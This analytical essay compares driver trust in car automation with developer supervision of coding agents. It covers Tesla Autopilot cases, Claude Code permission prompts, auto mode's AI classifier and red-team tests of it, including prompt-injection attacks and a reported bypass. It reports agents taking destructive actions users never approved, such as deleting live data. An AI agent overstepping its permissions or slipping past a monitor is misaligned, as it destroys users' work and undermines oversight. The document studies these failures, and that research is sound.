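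The argument that checking less can be reasonable is harder to apply to driving. Glancing at a phone causes no harm on nearly every trip, so drivers get no feedback that it is dangerous until they crash. Still, distraction under automation doesn't prove that the automation causes more crashes than it prevents. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety cites research in which Level 2 systems improved safety, though it notes that this depends on drivers using them correctly and consistently.

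Design can help keep drivers involved, because a system that shuts off whenever the driver steers discourages drivers from stepping in. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports another study, in which drivers whose systems stayed on when they steered a little were more willing to take an active role in difficult situations than drivers whose systems switched off.

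### What's in the name Autopilot

Drivers often trust a Level 2 system before they first use it. In AAA's 2023 survey, 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive the car without supervision. Nearly one in ten drivers thought they could buy a car that would drive itself while they slept. The survey can't show that the names caused these beliefs, and people who own such cars may know better. But a name like Autopilot can be a trust-building tool, something that makes people more willing to delegate whether or not it makes the system safer.

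The most important legal case began with a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot when he dropped his phone. While he bent to look for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV with Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, had argued that even the name Autopilot showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people (Value the Markets, *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*).

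Tesla's lawyers replied that the verdict "defies common sense" and that carmakers can't be responsible for reckless drivers, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. They also objected to the jury hearing public statements about Autopilot by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive (Electrek, 2026).

Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports the company, lists the case as pending. The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group that also supports Tesla, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the company deserves no punishment because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory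 damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cut would leave punitive damages of about $128 million.

Tesla is right that McGee looked away, but a company can predict that some drivers will, and the road studies suggest that many do. McGee can be mostly responsible even if Tesla's marketing made his mistake more likely. However the blame is divided between them, Benavides Leon had not chosen to trust Autopilot.

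California took action against Tesla over how it had advertised Autopilot, but the company avoided a halt to its sales in the state, according to a headline in Claims Journal. The federal investigations are about how the cars behave. In October 2025 NHTSA opened one into 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving after reports that cars had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. The agency had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Reuters.

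That is one report for every 50,000 cars, but it isn't an accident rate, because most drivers who run an empty red light don't report it. The reports are more informative about supervision. CBS News' *U.S. launches probe into nearly 2.9 million Tesla cars over crashes* quotes the agency as saying that the system requires "a fully attentive driver". Each violation was therefore a mistake by the car that the driver didn't stop in time.

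In March 2026, a separate investigation covering 3.2 million Teslas reached a stage that often precedes a recall decision, according to CarPro's *Feds Upgrade Probe Of Tesla Self-Driving System* (2026). Regulators are concerned that Full Self-Driving may not detect when its view of the road is poor, or may not warn the driver, according to S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. A missing warning is most dangerous to drivers who have come to rely on warnings instead of watching the road.

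### Where trust may be justified

Driverless taxis frighten people more than driver assistance does, but they may be safer. Waymo reports that its cars have 90% fewer crashes than the average human driver and 82% fewer airbag deployments, according to Briefly's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis, But Only When They Show Up*. Those are the company's own comparisons, and Waymos have been in fatal crashes. But even if the true advantage were half as large, a passenger who drove herself instead would usually be taking the greater risk.

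In that case, much of the fear is disuse. Slotkin (2026) argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that people's belief that they drive better than average is delaying cars that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. In a late 2017 AAA survey, 73% of drivers rated themselves above average (Fortune, 2018), which supports the claim of overconfidence. The delay is harder to establish because people are signing up for rides faster than Waymo can offer them.

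Confidence in one company's record also shouldn't extend to another's. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reports that Tesla's robotaxis had driven about a million miles unsupervised at the Cybercab's launch, and that Waymo was some 200 million miles ahead. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. At that rate, human drivers would cause two or three deaths over Waymo's distance, so its record is good evidence about common crashes but not yet about deaths. Over Tesla's million miles, even a car with ten times the average death rate would have an 89% chance of killing nobody.

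Most surveys ask about "driverless cars" as if they were all the same, but a respondent's fear might be unwarranted when it comes to Waymo and still be reasonable for the Cybercab.

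## Permission prompts in Claude Code and how users stopped reading them

For most of its history, Claude Code relied on its user to check each step, much as a Level 2 car relies on its driver. Anthropic has published several sets of figures on how users did this, and many users stopped doing much of the checking within months. It is less clear whether they became careless or found a better way to supervise.

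### What a prompt shows, and the ways round it

At launch, Claude Code worked much like its manual mode does now. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that relying on permission prompts seemed workable because most users were developers, who could read a command and judge its risk.

A prompt to run a command shows a short description, such as "Run the test suite", followed by the command. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can allow it once, refuse it, or allow it and tell Claude Code not to ask again. For a file edit, the last option lasts until the session ends. For a command, Claude Code saves a rule that also covers later sessions in the same project.

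Users can also write standing rules by hand, and a small difference in wording can greatly change what the agent is allowed to do. A rule that allows `git log` lets the agent look through a project's history. A rule that allows everything beginning with `git` also lets it discard work that hasn't been saved to that history. A rule that allows Python is broader still, because the agent can write a Python program to do almost anything the user could.

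The most drastic way to avoid the prompts is bypass mode, which users turn on with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option. Anthropic tells people to use it only where the agent can't cause damage, such as inside a virtual machine.

A sandbox also cuts the number of prompts, because most commands inside it run without asking the user. Anthropic added one in October 2025, when its *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) was already warning of "approval fatigue" from constant clicking, and counted 84% fewer prompts with it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of permission designs, contrasts sandboxes with "always allow" options. Both reduce clicks, but each "always allow" expands what the agent can reach, while a correctly configured sandbox still limits it.

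Since August 2026, new sessions on most plans have started with an AI reviewer instead of permission prompts. The figures below come mainly from before then, when prompts were the default.

### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's autonomy study of February 2026 measured two ways users supervise Claude Code. They can approve actions beforehand, or let the agent run and interrupt it. The study also measured how long turns last. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

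| Measure | Newer users, or earlier | Experienced users, or later |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with no manual approval at all | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes (late September 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 45 seconds |

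Anthropic explains the first two rows by saying that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The doubling in the first row may partly reflect which users stay. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Others may have taken a while to change the default. The averages also don't show that the people who stopped approving are the same people who interrupt more.

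Even so, very experienced users kept some manual approval in more than half of their sessions. Prompts did hold back some delegation, whether because of users' reluctance or their inertia.

### Deployment overhang

Anthropic claims there is a deployment overhang, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they are given. Its main evidence is the length of the longest turns. Only one turn in 1,000 exceeds the 99.9th percentile length, so this figure reflects the most ambitious uses. It rose smoothly. If better models were the only reason for the growth, it should have jumped at each model release and stayed flat in between. Anthropic infers that existing models could already have worked alone for longer, and that regular users were coming to trust the agent and giving it harder tasks.

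That is a reasonable inference, but other things also change gradually. Anthropic improves the product daily, and some users probably take time to switch to a new model. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, which would be odd if trust had simply kept growing. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the newcomers changed the mix of users and that people went back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

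Anthropic also compares its data with an estimate from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR measures how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs.

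The success rate seems a bigger problem for the comparison. If an agent fails half the time, checking on it before the five hours are up isn't overcautious. The 45-second median probably has little to do with caution, since many requests are small enough to finish that quickly.

There is probably an overhang, but these numbers don't show how large it is or how much of it is due to reluctance. The Claude Code figures also come overwhelmingly from software work, where people can run the result to check whether it works. Anthropic expects that trust may grow more slowly in fields such as law and finance, where checking an agent's work takes more effort.

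### Approval rates and standing rules

Users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%. The rise in the rate is slightly stronger evidence, because users had meanwhile been adding standing rules for commands they saw often, so the remaining prompts should have been less routine and drawn more refusals. But the agent may have been proposing fewer bad actions, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated the two figures the same way.

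The rules themselves are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these users had at least one broad rule. Of all active command-line users, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had a rule, such as the one for Python, that Anthropic considers equivalent in practice.

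Claude Code users can set up rules that let the most dangerous commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says many users do this for convenience. These users may still see prompts for other commands, and may feel in control because of them.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. How risky this is depends on where the agent was running. Anthropic recommends running bypass mode in an empty virtual machine, but running it on a laptop full of passwords is dangerous. The published figures don't separate the two.

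### Better supervision or fatigue?

Users may have stopped reading the prompts because they learned that approving every step wastes attention, so they instead read the plan, watch the agent's progress and stop it when it goes astray. Or they may have got tired of clicking, and an observer could mistake their fatigue for trust.

The two readings lead to different predictions. If people are supervising better, they should check dangerous actions most closely, add other safeguards when they give the agent more freedom, and be more careful when they know about accidents. If they are tired, they should check less as prompts repeat and when they face deadlines, however dangerous the action is.

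The best evidence that supervision can be improved comes from plans. When Claude Code proposes a plan before it starts work, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single actions, so they can clearly still say no. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it is about what the user wants. But rejecting a plan sends the agent back to revise it, so many of these rejections are probably ordinary edits rather than signs of alarm.

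Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found a similar division of labour. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. Experts delegated more per request, setting off about 12 actions compared with a novice's five, and their sessions ended in confirmed success about twice as often. A finished task isn't necessarily a safe one, though. Claude judged expertise partly by how precise people's instructions were, and precise instructions would help a session succeed whatever the user's expertise.

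People also say they are more careful with riskier permissions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 56.1% said they would never give an agent full administrator rights.

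The same survey also supports the fatigue explanation. Only 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another often approved without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Some of the decline may be earned trust, since 31.8% watched less closely once an agent had proved reliable, but being in a rush doesn't make a command safer. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of what a user wants in future.

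They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Participants who could set standing rules in advance mostly chose to have the agent ask them. When the agent then tried to do more than the task called for, people approved most of those actions. Asking to be consulted is a form of reluctance to delegate, but it didn't stop most of the agent's unnecessary actions.

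### Developers who check the code but not the commands

The results of a larger survey don't fit well with the idea that users are supervising agents better. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers in August and September 2026 how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Careful code review can't replace reviewing actions, because an agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

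Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they used no more safeguards than other developers.

Developers who knew of accidents weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because heavy users hear about more incidents and click through more prompts. The 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less review than others for six of the seven types of action. The strongest version of the claim about reluctance requires users to become more careful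 when they hear of other people's failures, which these results make hard to believe.

Developers were a little more careful with some actions than with others. Only 21% often approved access to secrets such as passwords without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet and outside tools. But how much freedom they gave agents depended far more on the developer than on the kind of work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation, while differences between activities, such as testing, planning and security, accounted for 2.1%. The activity is only a rough guide to risk, but it should have mattered more if developers were basing freedom on risk.

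These habits are self-reported, and Wu and colleagues didn't ask about standing rules. Approving a familiar command at a glance can also be sensible.

### What interruptions catch

Users seem to interrupt agents mostly for reasons other than stopping dangerous actions, even if interrupting has replaced approving as a safety check. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to correct the agent or supply missing technical context (32%), and the next was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping something dangerous wasn't among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have stopped dangerous actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

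Interrupting is also a poor defence against the worst mistakes. A user who notices after ten minutes that the agent has chosen a bad approach can stop it and lose only those ten minutes, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before she has read it. Anthropic concedes that this style of supervision is fallible too, because users must be technical and attentive enough to notice the agent going off track. That gets harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

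People also supervise agents less on the hardest tasks. On Anthropic's developer interface, a person was involved in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks and 67% in the most complex ones. This may be unavoidable, since nobody can approve thousands of steps one by one, but it means people check less where mistakes are harder to spot.

The evidence suggests that users supervise the direction of the work fairly well but single actions badly. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting time, the usual result of a misunderstood task, but a bad way to avoid accidents, since a single command can cause one. Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position because it sells agents, but the surveys support it.

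### The same reviewers over seven months

Most of these studies compare different people, so they can't show whether individuals change over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to projects on GitHub in 2025. Reviewing code differs from answering permission prompts because the reviewer sees finished code and can take as long as she likes. Over 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last. The approval rate for code written by humans in the same projects didn't rise.

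Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers commented less as they approved more. But better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, so this isn't decisive. The study had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates while it ran. Stronger evidence for habit is that approval rose with each reviewer's own experience but hardly changed with the date. If better agents were the main cause, newcomers in July should have approved more than newcomers in January.

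### Damaged files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that destroyed or leaked files or had flaws that would let them do so. The reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026, and 97 of them were about Claude Code. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the permission prompt didn't make clear what the command would do, with some reports involving both.

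The reports can't show how much riskier it is to skip the prompts, because nobody knows how many sessions without prompts ended well, and people rarely post about an accident they prevented by clicking "no". But among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 40% involved some permanent loss.

The 31 reports of unclear prompts also suggest that reading a prompt carefully is not always enough to judge it. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a user who allows it is approving whatever that file contains, and she would have to read the file to judge the request properly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* found that most prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were more careful about destructive commands and three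 other types of action, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen which files they affect. It asks beforehand only about sensitive access, because nobody can undo the leak of a password. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. The user still has to read the list of changes at the end, but makes one decision about visible effects instead of hundreds about commands.

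## Claude Code's change from user approval to automated approval

Claude Code users approved nearly every permission prompt, and Anthropic mostly responded by giving the job to another reviewer rather than trying to make users read more carefully. In March 2026 it released auto mode, in which a second AI model allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a safer choice for people who skipped permission checks to leave long tasks running. At first it was a research preview on the Team plan, and users had to turn it on.

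On 14 August, auto mode became the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Hall (2026) reported the change in *PSA* the same day. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on those plans would make the same change a week later. By December, new versions of Claude Code started in auto mode on other plans too, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

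### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic's engineers described the process in March. Each action goes through up to five steps.

1. If the action only reads or searches files, or matches a narrow rule the user has written, it runs. Auto mode sets aside broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program.
2. If the action edits a file inside the project folder, it also runs, since the user can inspect the edit later and undo it.
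3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the second model, called the classifier. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
5. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running where nobody can answer, it stops.

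In the earlier example of the online shop, the agent could read the code and repair the bug without review. It would need the classifier's approval to run the tests and to send the customer the email the programmer had asked for, and the classifier would probably approve both. If the agent tried to wipe the live database to make a test pass, the classifier should block it.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad action and keeps instructions hidden in web pages from reaching the classifier. But the classifier sometimes lacks facts it needs. If the agent tries to cancel a job on a shared computer, for example, the classifier may be unable to determine whether the agent looked the job up or guessed. A separate filter scans what the agent reads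 and adds a warning if the text seems to contain planted instructions.

The second look in step 4 makes auto mode more convenient but less safe. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff, the quick answer alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the second look raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Since 17% of 52 is about nine actions, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

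In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's main evidence for changing the default is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom it paid through a research company. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the study software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

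| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change. The decline fits the older experiments on complacency. Some of it may also be because people who approve without reading get through more prompts, so they make up a larger share of the testers who got that far.

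The table also shows that having a tester review the commands that auto mode allowed would have added little. Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, the testers refused only six (5%). They did worse on these than on the rest, so some of the same commands seem to be difficult for both.

Anthropic designed and paid for this study, and it sells the product that performed better. The testers weren't risking their own databases, so developers working on their own projects might well be more careful. The commands also suited the classifier, because its known weakness is judging how far a user's consent goes, which matters little when a command is clearly dangerous and presumably unrelated to the task.

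These are good reasons to doubt the exact figures, but real users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode. Users rarely refuse anything, so auto mode is probably better than most of them at stopping obviously dangerous commands.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

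These data have an advantage over the experiment because the users were working on their own projects. But the figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often sessions end in harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then be slightly worse, with serious harm in 7.2 of every 10,000 sessions, compared with 6.3 in manual mode. Anthropic could settle which mode is worse by publishing the share of sessions it flags in each.

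Users also had to choose auto mode at the time, and those who did may have been doing different work.

### Tests by outside companies

Two other companies tested auto mode with Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had no access to. Across both sets, the share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately harsher than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

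Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the project as a pilot for developing Apollo's testing methods. Apollo is also building a monitoring tool for coding agents, according to its *AI Agent Monitoring*, so it has a commercial interest in the field.

The other company, Trajectory Labs, tested resistance to prompt injection. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. In bypass mode, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same models. Because the models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks, the test could show little about how much protection auto mode adds.

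The results for OpenAI's Codex better show what an automated reviewer can add. Attacks on Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with its own automated reviewer. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so the gap between the two products may have changed.

### Independent tests and critics

Auto mode did much worse on harder cases in a test by researchers without ties to Anthropic. In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate*) gave it 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits, such as which files a clean-up should cover, were not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded those limits.

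Part of the problem was that the classifier doesn't review edits inside the project folder, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Even among the actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose unusually ambiguous tasks. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. But in Anthropic's own 52 cases, the classifier also had trouble telling how much the user had agreed to.

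In an October test, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used legitimate programming requests that cause harm if an agent carries them out naively, for example by leaking a password or deleting data. They report in *Shall We Approve?* that harm occurred in 14.8% of these tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. In a second set of tasks, they hid the harm inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, so the text of the command didn't reveal it. The harm rate was then 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval. The researchers ran auto mode with an agent and a classifier model from other companies, so the shipped product may do better. Their own system runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, records what changed, and then decides whether to keep the result. When it replaced auto mode's classifier, with the same models, the harm rate fell to 10.0% on the first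 set and 6.9% on the second.

The programmer Willison (2026) wrote in March that he preferred a sandbox with fixed limits to an AI reviewer. In August he accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve actions all day, but he pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed and asked for more independent confirmation. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, similarly called auto mode imperfect but much safer than bypass mode, and noted that many people had been clicking "yes" without thinking.

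Willison was right to want more testing. On 27 August, 13 days after auto mode became the default, he reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on it that, by Rehberger's account, worked 80% of the time. Trajectory Labs had used scenarios fixed in advance, whereas an attacker can keep changing an attack until it works.

### Why people did better in Yan's experiment

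Human reviewers look much more capable in Yan's experiment with a simulated agent. The agent handled email, travel and errands, and none of the 113 participants worked in software. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 11 were required for its tasks and seven went too far, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group of 34 participants had to approve or refuse every action. They refused 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones.

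That is more than four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, and several differences between the experiments could explain it. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were overreaching, while each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous prompt. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, and a lounge pass is easier to judge than a shell command. Yan's participants had first answered questions about which such actions they would want an agent to take, which may have made them more wary. Supervising was also their only task, a condition that kept people alert in the 1993 experiment with the gauges.

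Fatigue can't fully explain the gap between the two experiments. Yan's participants had only 18 prompts and spent about eight seconds on each, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The stakes can't explain the gap either, since nobody in either experiment could lose anything real.

Yan also measured something slightly different, because an action can go beyond the task and still be welcome. For example, 88% of this group let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding the phone call, they refused 68% of the overreaching actions.

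A second group, of 44 people, had an AI reviewer that allowed eight of the required actions and referred the other ten actions to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. Participants approved 46.1% of those seven. They refused slightly fewer than the people who had seen all 18 prompts, so making bad actions a larger share of the prompts evidently doesn't make people refuse more of them.

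So even if an AI reviewer catches every overreaching action, nearly half of them can still go ahead if it asks the user to decide. Claude Code mostly avoids this by blocking the action and telling the agent to find another way. But after repeated blocks it asks the user, and by then the agent may have been working towards the same bad outcome for some time.

Feeling in control didn't mean people were safe, either. People in all three of Yan's groups reported a high level of control, including the group that set standing rules in advance and stopped only 40% of the overreach.

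### How much could delegation grow?

Auto mode also makes it easier to delegate more, which could cancel out the benefit of a better reviewer. The experiment with 1,053 testers gives a break-even point:

break-even growth = commands that people missed ÷ commands that auto mode missed = 910 ÷ 116 ≈ 7.8

If users delegated 7.8 times as much as before, auto mode would miss as many dangerous commands as users did when they approved commands themselves. If they delegated twice as much, it would miss about a quarter as many.

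The calculation assumes that the mix of actions stays the same, but it may change because people can use auto mode for work they would never have supervised step by step. If dangerous actions became twice as common, the break-even point would fall to 3.9.

It also assumes that each missed command does the same damage as before. An agent working alone overnight can do more harm before anyone notices. If the average damage also doubled, the break-even point would fall to about two.

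The third assumption is that errors are independent, meaning that one miss doesn't make another more likely. Tired users make different mistakes at different times, but a flaw in the classifier affects everyone who uses it. A shared flaw doesn't change the average number of misses if the miss rate stays at 11%, but it makes many misses on the same day more likely. The miss rate will rise if attackers learn where the flaw is.

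The result also depends heavily on which catch rates go into it.

| People's catch rate | Auto mode's catch rate | Break-even growth |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 89% (same commands) | 7.8 times |
| 5% (the same testers after 50 prompts) | 89% | 8.6 times |
| 59.6% (Yan's first group) | 89% | 3.7 times |
| 13.6% | 19% (ambiguous tasks, Ji and colleagues) | 1.1 times |
| 59.6% | 19% | 0.5 times |

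The last three rows combine tests that used different actions, so they show only how much the answer can change. In the last row, auto mode would be worse than the user even if delegation didn't grow.

It is hard to tell how much delegation has grown. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (completed code changes ready for review). If delegation had also grown by 25%, auto mode would miss about 145 dangerous commands for every 910 that people used to miss. But pull requests are a rough measure of how many actions an agent takes, and keen users may have been both more productive and quicker to adopt auto mode.

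Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports on Anthropic's behalf that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Nine is more than 7.8, but the two numbers aren't comparable, because an agent doing exactly the same work with fewer prompts would also go longer without interruption. Individual users seem to be delegating far more. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he often runs three or four sessions at once, and that one agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests. Even a fourfold increase in delegated work would leave missed commands at about half their old number, if the other assumptions held.

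### Can a safety measure make a later failure worse?

The break-even point concerns the number of failures, but Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) are concerned with how bad the first one will be. In their philosophy paper, *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, they imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from eventually falling. Giving her the chalk would be wrong, because a fall from four feet breaks a few bones and a fall from much higher could kill her.

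They apply the same reasoning to AI with four premises:

1. AI will have a safety failure at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

The three philosophers offer the argument as a puzzle because it seems sound but its conclusion, that we shouldn't provide safety measures, is hard to believe. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel doesn't become more dangerous over time.

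Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise and hope that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes outpace safety, and the later that happened, the greater the damage would be.

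Others would soften the fall instead, which challenges the second premise. The philosophers think this has the same limits and can delay failure until AI is more powerful. But they concede that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea, because the climber could grab them as she falls, so she might climb higher and still be hurt less.

The third kind of reply is that the first failure isn't the only thing that matters. People may learn from it, AI may do much good before it happens, or a catastrophe may be coming anyway, in which case preventing smaller disasters before it is worthwhile. Cappelen and colleagues respond that their reasoning applies again to every later climb, and that the expected benefits are speculative. They also suggest that if AI seems safe, it will attract more money, which could make the catastrophe happen sooner.

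Readers raised two objections under the forum post of the paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne. One asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion, which isn't quite fair, since each premise can be disputed separately. The other pointed out that many safety advocates mainly want a pause in development. This objection seems better, because a pause keeps the climber near the ground and so makes the third premise false.

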